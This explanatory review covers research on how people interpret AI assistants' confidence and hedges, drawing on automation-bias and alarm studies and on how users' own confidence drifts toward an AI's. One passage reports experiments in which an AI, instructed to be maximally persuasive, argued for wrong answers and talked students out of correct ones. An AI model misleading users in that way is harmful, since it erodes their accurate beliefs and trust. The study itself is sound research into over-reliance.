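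In the first experiment, 126 people received no feedback, even during practice. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed that its confidence figures were off, and most of the others thought the figures were about right. They then used the figures as if they were accurate. Working with the calibrated AI raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points over people's own first guesses, compared with 7.2 for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one.

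In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on each practice photograph and the AI's overall score. This time about three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognized its fault, but that didn't help them much. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, and neither gain was significantly larger than in the first experiment. People trusted the AI's answers less, as well as its confidence figures, although the answers were just as accurate. They adopted 46% of the overconfident AI's suggestions, compared with 70% in the first experiment and 59% of the calibrated AI's suggestions in the second.

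People needed to make only a small correction, reading "80%" as 70%. The warning's wording may have encouraged them to overcorrect, because Li and colleagues explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. People also received the warning together with the practice verdicts, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

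Ten verdicts alone were too few to show the size of the gap. If an AI is right 70% of the time, its score over ten answers has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 points, and the gap was only 10. A gap of that size would reach twice its standard error only after 84 verdicts. Li and Steyvers' participants learned from fewer, but their AIs had much larger faults and far more informative figures.

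### When no verdict comes back

Users seldom find out quickly and clearly whether an assistant's answer to an everyday question was right. If it puts the chance of a train strike on Friday at 70%, the user learns on Friday whether the strike happens. But a rash may clear up whether or not the assistant identified it correctly, and the user may never learn whether it was right about an old tax rule. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results of financial or career advice arrive late and depend on many other things, while many historical and political questions are never settled. Sometimes acting on the advice prevents anyone from checking it. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects an applicant on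 a model's advice and so never sees how the applicant would have done. Delay also makes it harder to work out which piece of advice was wrong, a problem that *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines with people who play games alongside several AI advisers.

If the user doesn't learn whether an answer was right, there is no *g<sub>t</sub>* and therefore no prediction error, so the update rule leaves her interpretation of the assistant's confidence unchanged. After a thousand questions she still reads "90%" as 89%, however often the assistant has been wrong.

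The experiments by Jones and colleagues come close to confirming this. In the most rigorous one, 203 students answered thirty reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI, for up to five minutes each. For each student, the AI argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer the student had got right. Students were, on average, 95% sure of that answer. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right talked 67% into the wrong answer, and the AI that had always been wrong talked 21% into it. Among students who had no feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded 38% and the other persuaded 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students were unsure about the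 last question, and the two AIs succeeded 90% and 89% of the time.

The students without feedback could partly tell the AI's true arguments from its false ones. During the first four conversations, they gave in to 81% of its true arguments when it disagreed with them, but to only 48% of its false ones. They had often rejected its false arguments, but they trusted it no less in the last conversation. Perhaps they had no reason to count the earlier disagreements against it, because nothing had confirmed that they were right to resist.

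People also tended to trust the AI from the start. In another of the experiments, GPT-5 won 83% of its first disagreements with people, before it had any track record, and 90% after four right answers. The increase was not significant, and Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust and lose it when they see errors. Li and Steyvers' estimate of initial trust is also above zero, so a user who never learns whether the AI's answers were right is likely to stay too trusting rather than too sceptical. However, Jones and colleagues had instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible, which ordinary assistants are not instructed to be.

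### What people use instead of a verdict

Users who get no feedback can still learn by using their own opinions as a substitute. If a user is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question and the assistant disagrees, then from her point of view it has a 20% chance of being right. When 0.20 replaces the missing verdict in the update rule, the newcomer's estimate of how often the assistant is right when it says "90%" falls from 89% to 80%. A proven error would cause a larger drop.

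Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found evidence that people learn whether an adviser's confidence is informative. Their 46 participants made 500 quick judgements about which of two boxes held more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers who had human faces and voices. Each adviser said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the other half. Two were always right when they said "I'm sure", while the other two were no more accurate when they said it than when they said "I think". Even without feedback, participants were influenced more by the advisers whose confidence was informative. Participants who received feedback also gave extra weight to "I'm sure" from those advisers in particular. The group without feedback showed a weaker trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically reliable.

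These results fit with those of Jones and colleagues, given the difference in the questions. People comparing dots are right more often when they feel sure, so they can use their confidence to judge whether an answer is correct. Jones and colleagues chose questions on which each student had been confidently right half the time and confidently wrong the other half, so confidence didn't help the students judge. Everyday use probably falls between the two, but people often ask an assistant about things they know little about, and their confidence is a weak guide on those topics.

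Agreement can also mislead people about an adviser's accuracy. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung made some advisers share the participants' mistakes. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed how often an adviser agreed with them, not how often it was right. Accuracy still had some effect on their decisions, but agreement had more. Lu and Yin found a similar pattern with a model that predicted the outcome of speed dates. The more often it agreed with people on cases they felt confident about, the more they relied on it later. Once people learned how accurate the model had been overall, agreement no longer made much difference. Telling users an assistant's true overall accuracy might therefore partly replace feedback on many separate answers, although they couldn't tell from that figure which of the assistant's confidence levels are off.

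People also adjust to a speaker's habits when they interpret verbal hedges, whether or not the speaker is right. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents. One mixed moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's..." with emphatic ones, and the other mixed the same moderate phrases with doubtful ones. The game showed only the opening phrase and never the answer. People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the agent that usually sounded doubtful, and for "I'm pretty sure" the difference was 20%. They seem to have judged each phrase by whether the agent sounded surer than usual, which is sensible if both agents are equally accurate but a mistake if the doubtful agent has good reason to be doubtful.

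### How long a translation takes to learn, and how long it lasts

A user who asks an assistant five questions a day and learns whether one answer in twenty is correct would need 200 days to get feedback on 50 answers. Li and Steyvers' participants got that much in nine minutes. Her feedback would also come from a biased sample of answers. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges looked up the hedged answers more often than the unhedged ones. A user who checks this way gets most of her evidence about answers she already doubts, and is least likely to discover the confident errors, from which she would learn the most.

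By the time a user has learned how to interpret an assistant's confidence, the assistant may have changed. Jones and colleagues had to move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 partway through their project because OpenAI had retired the older model. The same wording can be informative from one model and nearly worthless from another, so what a user learned from the old model may be wrong for its replacement. To find out, the user would need to learn whether the new model's answers were right.

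A user's own calibration also matters, because she judges the assistant by her own confidence when she doesn't find out which answers were right. Suppose she is right only 60% of the time when she feels 90% sure of a yes-or-no answer. When the assistant disagrees with such an answer, she gives it a 10% chance of being right, but the actual chance is at least 40% if the assistant does better than guessing. She will therefore trust the assistant less for correcting her. Regular feedback on outcomes would prevent this, and it may also protect her confidence in herself.

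## When users stop paying attention to hedges

Even a user who knows how reliable an assistant's hedges are may stop acting on them. The assistant may be right so often that checking seems a waste of time, or it may hedge so many correct answers that she starts to ignore the hedges. Psychologists studied both problems long before chatbots, in people who worked with automated aids in cockpits and control rooms. Some of those aids reported how certain they were, which makes them the closest precedent for a hedging assistant.

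### When the aid is nearly always right

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brings together research on automation complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had usually treated separately. Complacency is a lack of checking, and automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own look at the evidence. This bias produces errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, when she follows wrong advice. A user who misses a mistake because the assistant's answer came without a hedge has made something like an omission error. A user who copies a wrong tax deadline from the assistant while the correct one is open in another tab has made a commission error.

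Attention plays a central part in both. People become complacent when an automated task competes with their other tasks. If an aid fails in two of every hundred cases, 98 of every hundred checks find nothing, and each check takes time from work that nobody else will do. Steady reliability makes complacency worse. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people caught far fewer of an aid's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low.

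Experience with an automated aid doesn't seem to make people much better at catching its mistakes. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an aid that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable monitored the instruments for faults. People caught fewer of the faults the aid missed when it was more reliable, and they did not improve over three sessions of about 100 minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. So telling users to verify everything is unlikely to be enough.

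Checking less does not always lead to worse results, though. Onnasch and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 studies in which people and their aids did better together as the aids became more reliable, even if the people missed more of the aids' failures. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. Onnasch and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 65 students watched engine gauges while doing two other tasks. Every group with an alarm did better on the gauges than the group without one, but the group with the least reliable alarm (about 69%) had to watch the gauges more closely and did worse on another task. A user who checks less as her assistant improves may be behaving sensibly, depending on how much harm the remaining errors do her.

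### When most warnings are false

People can also stop paying attention to alarms that go off too often. Engineers tend to set alarms to react to weak signs of trouble because missing a fire is worse than raising a false alarm. After enough false alarms, people respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

The share of alarms that are true is the alarm's positive predictive value. It depends on how good the alarm is and also on how common the trouble is. If *b* is the share of cases with a real fault, *h* the share of faults that set off the alarm, and *f* the share of sound cases that set it off, then

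$$\text{PPV} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used an alarm that sounded in 80% of faulty cases and 40% of fault-free ones. The share of its alarms that are true depends on how common faults are where it is installed. About 10% are true when one case in twenty is faulty, and about 90% when four in five are.

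In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When it flagged a container, they had to decide whether to rework it, without being able to inspect it themselves. The students were split into five groups, whose alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Everyone practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for wrong decisions, and then saw how often the alarms had been true. They then worked through two blocks of about 13 minutes without the buzzer.

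By the second block, people responded to about 16% of alarms when one in ten was true, and to almost all of them when at least seven in ten were true. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. The differences between the groups had grown since the first block, so practice made people neglect unreliable alarms more.

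Ignoring the alarms was often the best policy. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a person whose alarms were true 10% of the time would make the right decision on 90% of them by ignoring every one. Ignoring them also left more time for the sums.

In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) analysed what appear to be the same 56 people. How often participants responded to the alarms depended on how often they thought the alarms were true, and their stated trust did not explain the connection. Trust was lowest for the alarm that was right half the time, perhaps because it was the least predictable. Asking users whether they trust an assistant may therefore reveal little about whether they act on its hedges.

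In three further experiments, Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms against the underlying data. Participants then ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort, although a heavier workload changed this result. Users may likewise ignore fewer hedges if they can see at once what to look up, and more if they are busy.

### Alarms that report their certainty

In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which signals how likely a fault is. A typical version shows red for a probable fault and amber for a possible one.

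*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) tested an alarm with two warning levels in the chemical plant with 60 people. Half had an ordinary alarm with a single red light. The others had an alarm that went off for the same number of containers but used red for a molecular weight that was "too high" and amber for one that was "possibly too high". In each half, some participants could open a picture of the container to find out for certain whether it was faulty. Everyone practised on 60 containers with feedback and then judged 100 without it, in about 15 minutes. The researchers did not test them without an alarm afterwards.

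| Alert | Number per 100 containers | Share true | Acted on when checking was impossible | Acted on unchecked when checking was possible | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red | 68 | 43% | 70% | 1% | 92% |
| Likelihood red | 16 | 88% | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Likelihood amber | 52 | 29% | 31% | 1% | 92% |

When people couldn't check, those with the likelihood alarm made fewer wrong decisions than those with the ordinary alarm. When they could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the likelihood-alarm group spent less time checking red alerts. That group also completed more orders, whether or not they could check. Hedges should help users in the same way, by letting them save their checking for doubtful answers and spend more time on their work.

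However, the cry-wolf effect had shifted to the amber alerts. About 15 of the 52 containers with amber alerts were faulty, so people who ignored 69% of those alerts without knowing which were correct would have let through about ten faults. Yet they trusted the likelihood alarm more than the ordinary one. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people don't count a false amber alert as a mistake, because "possibly too high" is still a fair statement about a container that turns out to be fine. Hedges may protect an assistant's reputation in the same way, even if users ignore them.

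*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared the ordinary alarm with three-level and four-level versions, counting green as a level. The 44 students in the study could not check the containers. They made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with the ordinary alarm, but the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and they missed about as many faults with every alarm. With four levels, they responded to all 16 red alerts, 12 of the 18 amber ones and one of the 34 yellow ones, although 18% of the yellow alerts were true.

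They may have reduced the four levels to two, "act" and "ignore". The same laboratory later tried an ordinary alarm that stayed silent for the doubtful cases people had been ignoring. This alarm missed more faults by design, but the 60 students in that experiment missed the fewest faults with it because they almost always obeyed it. Users of an assistant that expresses seven levels of doubt may similarly distinguish only two, and they might miss fewer errors if the assistant dropped its faintest hedges.

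Likelihood alarms have not always helped. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from a third alarm level when student pilots watched for air traffic while keeping a cursor on target. In their first experiment, with twelve pilots, the extra level sped up responses when the cursor was easy to control and slowed them when it was hard. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the levels in this experiment reflected how close two aircraft would come, which isn't quite the same as how likely the alarm was to be right. But Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, also found no advantage over ordinary alarms when they made the underlying data harder to look at.

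A recent experiment suggests that graded certainty can even do harm when the aid is very reliable. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students at Tsinghua University looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-rays of bags, with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The ordinary form of the aid labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe", and the likelihood form added "Warning" and "Possible safe". Participants knew how reliable the aid was, judged 100 images with each form, and finished in about 45 minutes. The experiment did not test them without the aid afterwards.

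Zhou measured how well they told dangerous bags from safe ones by sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of dangerous bags that a person calls dangerous, *F* is the share of safe bags she calls dangerous, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who guesses has a sensitivity of zero. The 90% aid flagged 90% of dangerous bags and 10% of safe ones, so its sensitivity was 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

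With the likelihood alarm, sensitivity was highest at 80% reliability. At 90% it fell to 1.87, well below what people would have achieved by obeying the alarm. Sensitivity with the ordinary alarm at 90% was significantly higher, at about 2.8. The two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%. The rise and fall across the three likelihood groups was not significant either, so the apparent peak at 80% could be due to chance. The analysis includes only 18 people, six at each reliability level.

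Uninformative hedges can't explain the result for the aid that was 90% accurate. By Zhou's settings, the two uncertain messages appeared on 16 of every 100 images and covered six of the aid's ten errors, while the confident messages were wrong on only four of the other 84. Zhou suggests that the additional messages caused stress and confusion. They may instead have encouraged people to overrule an aid that was better at the task than they were, since Zhou puts most participants' unaided sensitivity at about 2. The rough calculation for randomly placed hedges showed the same danger, but these hedges were informative. Still, six people are far too few to settle whether accurate assistants should hedge less.

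### When a hedge is worth checking

A simple rule separates sensible neglect of hedges from complacency. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error, given the hedge, times the cost of an error is greater than the cost of checking:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge}) \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{check}}$$

The same rule applies to answers without a hedge, using the chance of error for those answers. The rule assumes that a check always finds the mistake. If checks find only half of the mistakes, the left side halves.

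A hypothetical assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. If it hedges 8 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones, a hedged answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. If it hedges the same 8 wrong answers but 60 right ones, the chance is only 12%. The table also uses made-up figures of 5 minutes to check an answer and 30 minutes lost to each error that gets through. With those figures, checking saves time on average when the chance of error is above 17%.

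| Answers hedged | Hedged answers wrong | Unhedged answers wrong | Time lost if she checks nothing | Checks hedged answers only | Checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong, 12 right | 40% | 2.5% | 300 min | 160 min | 500 min |
| 8 wrong, 60 right | 12% | 6% | 300 min | 400 min | 500 min |

With the assistant that hedges sparingly, the user should check the hedged answers and leave the rest. With the one that hedges liberally, she should ignore the hedges, even though they mark the same eight errors, because catching those errors would also take 60 checks that find nothing.

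The stakes can change this. The sparing assistant's hedges are a useful guide to what to check when an error would be between 2.5 and 40 times as bad as having to check. Below that range she should check nothing, and above it she should check everything. For the liberal assistant, the range is only 8.5 to 16 times. So hedges still carry some information when an assistant hedges heavily, but they should affect what a user does in only a few situations.

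As an assistant becomes more accurate, its hedged answers can become less worth checking, just as alarms are mostly false where faults are rare. Suppose the sparing assistant improves until only 2 answers in 100 are wrong, and still hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 13% of its right ones. A hedged answer now has about an 11% chance of being wrong, down from 40%. Given the costs in the table, the user should stop checking hedged answers, even though the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before. To keep them worth checking, the assistant would have to hedge a smaller share of its right answers as it improved.

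People follow such a rule only loosely. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students a blurry grid of digits for one second, along with an aid's verdict on whether it contained a 3. Participants gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 2 points for another look. Since a wrong answer left them 20 points worse off than a right one, a second look that settled the matter was worth taking whenever the chance of error exceeded 10%. The aids' verdicts were wrong 20% to 40% of the time, so anyone relying on them alone should always have looked again.

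Participants looked again more often when the researchers called the task cancer screening than when they called it sorting tissue, although the points were the same. This difference appeared only with the aid that gave the most false alarms. The cancer version also used red and green signals instead of two shades of blue, so the colours may have contributed. Participants did not check less across two blocks of 80 images, which is some evidence against a quick decline in checking, at least when another look takes one click and each mistake is penalized.

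### Disclaimers that never change

Under the checking rule, a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check, because it appears below right and wrong answers alike. If 10% of all answers are wrong, 10% of the answers with the disclaimer are wrong. A new user could still learn from it that the assistant is fallible, but after that she loses nothing by skipping it.

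Habituation is a different process, in which people respond less to something simply because they have met it many times. A user who has stopped noticing hedges might miss an important one, whereas a user who ignores them on purpose could start heeding them again when she learns that the assistant has become less reliable.

The best evidence on how attention changes over weeks comes from computer security. In a 2018 paper, Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over five working days. Attention declined, though it partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people increasingly disregarded privacy warnings when installing apps on their phones, but they disregarded fewer when the appearance of the warnings kept changing.

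Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of the disclaimers on AI assistants, or of whether users check answers less from one week to the next. Based on the security results, users probably pay less attention to a fixed line of text within weeks. Hedges inside an answer vary in wording and position, which may slow this decline, but much of that benefit is lost if an assistant opens half its replies with "I'm not certain, but".

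### Where the comparison with alarms breaks down

People who respond to alarms usually find out soon whether the alarm was right. The participants in Berlin heard a buzzer during practice whenever they misjudged whether a container was faulty, so they learned which alerts they could safely ignore. Users of an assistant often get no such feedback. A user who skips its hedges may be reacting to how often they appear and how tedious checking is. She may have little idea of how often the hedged answers are wrong, so she could ignore useful hedges as easily as empty ones.

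The habit of ignoring hedges is also harder to reverse when users don't learn whether the answers were right. An operator who ignores a real fire alarm finds out about the mistake, and according to Onnasch and colleagues, even a single failure of an automated aid can affect people's trust and behaviour. But a user who accepts a wrong hedged answer and never learns of the mistake will remember the hedge as another unnecessary warning.

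Faults were also far more common in the tests of likelihood alarms than errors are in most conversations. About 30% of the containers and 30% of the bags in those tests were bad, whereas real faults are usually so rare that a realistic experiment would take far too long. If an assistant is wrong much less often, each check is less likely to find an error, and users would probably neglect its hedges more than these experiments suggest. However, a user can ask an assistant what it is unsure about, which she can't do with an alarm light, and the answer might turn a vague hedge into one she can check in a minute.

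## How an assistant's confidence changes users' confidence in themselves

Someone who regularly sees how confident an assistant is may become more or less sure of her own answers. Suppose an assistant is right about 80% of the time on tax questions and states an average confidence of 80%. If she comes to feel 80% sure of her own tax answers, she will be overconfident unless she is right as often as the assistant. Experiments on confidence alignment between people help explain why this might happen with an AI.

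### How people align with each other

*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which pairs of people made visual judgements and saw each other's answers and confidence. A computer then took the more confident partner's answer as the pair's decision. The partners' average confidence levels were closer together than when they worked alone. This was sensible, because otherwise someone who always claimed to be 95% sure would overrule a partner who never went above 80%, even if that partner was better at the task. But matching confidence worked best for partners of similar ability, and an assistant and its user often differ greatly in ability.

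People's confidence also aligns when they have no joint decision to make. Pescetelli and Yeung (2022), in *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, had people work alone, then in view of a partner's answers and confidence, then alone again. Their confidence converged almost immediately, and some of the effect lasted once they were alone again. Blanchard and colleagues also found alignment among 105 pairs who discussed general-knowledge questions aloud. Earlier work they cite found that partners come to use similar words for their confidence, so verbal hedges might spread the way percentages do.

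When two people's confidence levels converge, the less confident person usually adjusts more, which can leave the pair more confident overall but no more accurate. If an assistant's confidence is fixed, any convergence has to come from the user adjusting theirs.

### Whether people feel surer or only sound surer

People who report more confidence when paired with a confident partner may feel surer, or they may only be changing how they express themselves. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, tried to separate these possibilities in two experiments, with 29 and 59 people. Participants made quick visual judgements, such as which of two boxes held more dots. They believed their partners were earlier participants, but a computer generated the partners' answers. One partner's confidence averaged about 67% and the other's about 92%, though both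 were right about 80% of the time.

On a third of the questions, participants could take a second, easier look before settling on an answer. Someone who really feels less sure should take more second looks. Everyone completed two sessions, two to seven days apart. In one session, participants got no feedback on their answers, and the payment rule rewarded honest confidence. In the other, they learned the right answer each time, and the surer partner's answer counted for both.

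| Session | Rise in stated confidence with the surer partner | Second looks |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, separate answers | 4.5 and 5.7 points | Somewhat fewer with the surer partner (p = 0.09 and 0.10) |
| Feedback, surer answer counts | 7.4 and 7.5 points | No significant change |

Alignment shifted participants' general level of confidence by about as much as their confidence differed between right and wrong answers. Their accuracy hardly changed, and they were equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones with either partner.

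The second looks give weak evidence that people without feedback felt the change in confidence. When people had feedback and made a joint decision, they seem to have changed only the confidence they reported, so that their answers would count about as often as they should. Using an assistant is more like the session without feedback, since users often don't find out which answer was right and don't have to compete with the assistant over whose answer counts.

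Feedback may also protect people later. In the first experiment, participants who had the feedback session first were less affected by their partners' confidence in the other session. Friedemann and colleagues suggest that these participants already knew how good they were at the task. In the second experiment, the two sessions used different tasks and the order no longer mattered, so knowing how well they judge dots apparently doesn't protect people when they judge colours.

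A partner's confidence can affect how quickly people answer as well as how confident they say they are. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* (Esmaily and colleagues, 2023) found that people judging moving dots also answered faster with a confident partner, though no more accurately. The effect on confidence can also last after the partnership ends. *Confidence is contagious scientists find*, a news report from Birkbeck, University of London, describes experiments by Daniel Yon in which people who had worked with a confident partner remained more confident when alone, while those who had worked with an uncertain partner remained less confident.

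### The same drift with an AI

The income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues is the closest test of whether an AI's confidence has a lasting effect of this kind. The 270 participants, all living in the United States, used eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI that was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%, then another 40 alone. The session was meant to take about half an hour.

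In the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence on each question before they saw the AI's. They couldn't copy the AI's confidence figure for that question, so any alignment had to come from the figures they had seen on earlier questions.

For each stage, Li and colleagues calculated how far a participant's average confidence was from the AI's 80.4%. The table gives the change in this distance since the first stage as Cohen's *d*, which measures it in standard deviations. A negative number means that participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's.

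| Participants | With the AI | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| Without outcome feedback | −0.53 | −0.41 |
| With outcome feedback | −0.32 | −0.18 (not significant) |

Participants were right about 64% of the time without the AI's help, and their accuracy did not change significantly between stages, so improved skill doesn't explain why their confidence became more like the AI's. The shift was small, probably two or three percentage points with the AI and about two afterwards, judging by how much participants varied in the part of the experiment where the AI acted as an adviser.

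Participants who received feedback in all three stages moved their confidence less towards the AI's. When they worked alone again, the gap between their confidence and the AI's no longer differed significantly from the gap at the start. They may still have kept a little of the effect, since the estimate is in the same direction (p = 0.09). Li and colleagues think feedback drew participants' confidence towards their own accuracy, which was well below the AI's confidence.

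The form of collaboration made no significant difference. Some participants took the AI's advice and made the final decision, some had the more confident party's answer used as the joint decision, and some watched the AI decide. If people had aligned their confidence with the AI's only to win more of the decisions, those who watched would have had no reason to do so. Li and colleagues favour imitation as the explanation. People may instead have taken the AI's confidence as a sign that the questions were fairly easy, as Friedemann and colleagues suggest people do with each other. That inference is wrong when the questions are easy for the AI but hard for the user.

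After people who used the AI as an adviser had seen its advice, their average confidence in their final answers was within about 3 points of the AI's, compared with about 8 points for their first answers. Much of this closeness is reasonable, because they ended up agreeing with the AI on 88% of questions, which gave them some reason to match its confidence that they didn't have when they answered alone.

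The link between people's confidence and their skill also seemed to weaken. In the first stage, participants who predicted better were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 when participants worked with the AI and 0.03 when they worked alone afterwards. Because the correlation compares different people, it can't show whether any individual became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. It was also weak from the start, and Li and colleagues report no test of the fall.

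A more serious weakness is that no participants answered all 120 questions without an AI or worked with a less confident one. Most began below the AI's confidence of 80.4%, so anything that made them surer, including practice, would have brought them closer to it. Li and colleagues note that some people who started above the AI's figure came down. But people with extreme scores on a first test tend to score nearer the average on a second, so some movement from both sides would be likely anyway. The experiments with confident and cautious partners provide stronger evidence because the researchers varied the partner's confidence. Together, the studies make it likely that people's confidence aligns with an AI's, but the size of the lasting effect is less certain than it appears in the table.

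### Who becomes better calibrated and who becomes worse

When a person's confidence moves towards an AI's, her calibration can improve or worsen, depending on her own confidence and accuracy. Li and colleagues divide users into four types.

| Type | Confidence compared with own accuracy | Confidence compared with the AI's | Participants | Effect of moving towards the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Too high | Higher | 25 | Better calibration |
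| B | Too high | Lower | 201 | Worse calibration |
| C | Too low | Higher | 0 | Worse calibration |
| D | Too low | Lower | 44 | Better at first, then worse if she moves too far |

Moving towards an AI's level of confidence can widen or narrow the gap between a user's confidence and her accuracy. Suppose two users are each right 64% of the time, and each moves six points towards the same AI's confidence. One goes from an average confidence of 72% to 78%, so her gap grows from 8 points to 14. The other goes from 90% to 84%, so her gap shrinks from 26 points to 20.

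An underconfident user can become overconfident if her confidence rises too far. If she is right 74% of the time but only 70% confident, a rise to 80% leaves her 6 points overconfident. The third row of the table is empty because anyone in it would have to be right more than 80% of the time, and hardly anyone predicts incomes that well.

About three quarters of the participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's confidence risked making most people worse calibrated. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes the AI as high-confidence, but on average its confidence almost perfectly matched its accuracy. The harm came from people applying the AI's level of confidence to their own, less accurate answers. A more accurate assistant could therefore do more harm of this kind, because its higher confidence would be justified.

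Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with larger calibration errors also made less accurate final decisions while it was present. They more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, though they were also less likely to adopt the AI's wrong answers. These correlations don't prove that alignment caused the poorer decisions, but they fit an experiment with 249 people that Koch cites, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken.

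### Whether a more cautious assistant would help

If users' confidence moves towards an assistant's, an assistant that expresses less confidence might help the many users who are overconfident. Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident users with less confident AIs. Their experiment did not test this, because its only AI had an average confidence of 80.4%. It also expressed confidence in percentages, while most assistants use words. The experiment with white blood cells did test a cautious display.

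The results from Friedemann and colleagues allow a rough guess at how much caution would be needed. The two partners' average confidence differed by 25 points, and the confidence of people without feedback differed by about 5 points depending on their partner, a fifth as much. At that rate, an assistant that lowered its average confidence by 10 points would lower a user's by about 2. The user who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident would then be 6 points overconfident instead of 8. This assumes that people respond to an assistant as they do to a supposed human partner in a quick visual task.

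Understating confidence by 10 points would also make the assistant less useful, as it did in the experiment with city photographs. A 2-point improvement in self-confidence seems too small to justify that loss, and underconfident users could become worse calibrated. An assistant could instead adjust its caution to each user, but it would first need data on how often that user is right without its help.

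Accurate information about uncertainty might make people more modest without misleading them about the AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a language model's ordinary answers with three ways of displaying their uncertainty. People's average confidence in themselves was 4.25 with the ordinary answers and lower with every display, falling to 3.96 with the one that showed uncertainty about how parts of the answer were related. The paper suggests that this display made people more aware of the task's complexity. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and because people rated themselves while they had the AI's help, the lower figure may not reflect a lasting change.

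### When advice leaves no trace

A larger experiment found no lasting effect of AI advice on self-confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. For the second and third events, 146 participants, chosen at random, received advice written by GPT-4. The others planned all four events alone. Participants rated their confidence in planning each event from 1 to 7, before and after they planned it.

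Before the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, the people who had received advice were no more or less confident than the others, after adjusting for their initial confidence. Self-confidence fell slightly in both groups, and the estimated effect of the advice on this fall was almost exactly zero (p = 0.997).

| | Income prediction | Event planning |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the AI | 40 | 2 |
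| AI's stated confidence | A percentage for each answer | None |
| Tasks before and after | Same kind of question | Different kinds of event |
| Self-confidence measured | After each answer | Before and after each plan |
| Comparison group without AI | No | Yes |
| Unaided test | 40 questions, same session | One event, same session |
| Lasting change | Yes, mainly without feedback | None found |

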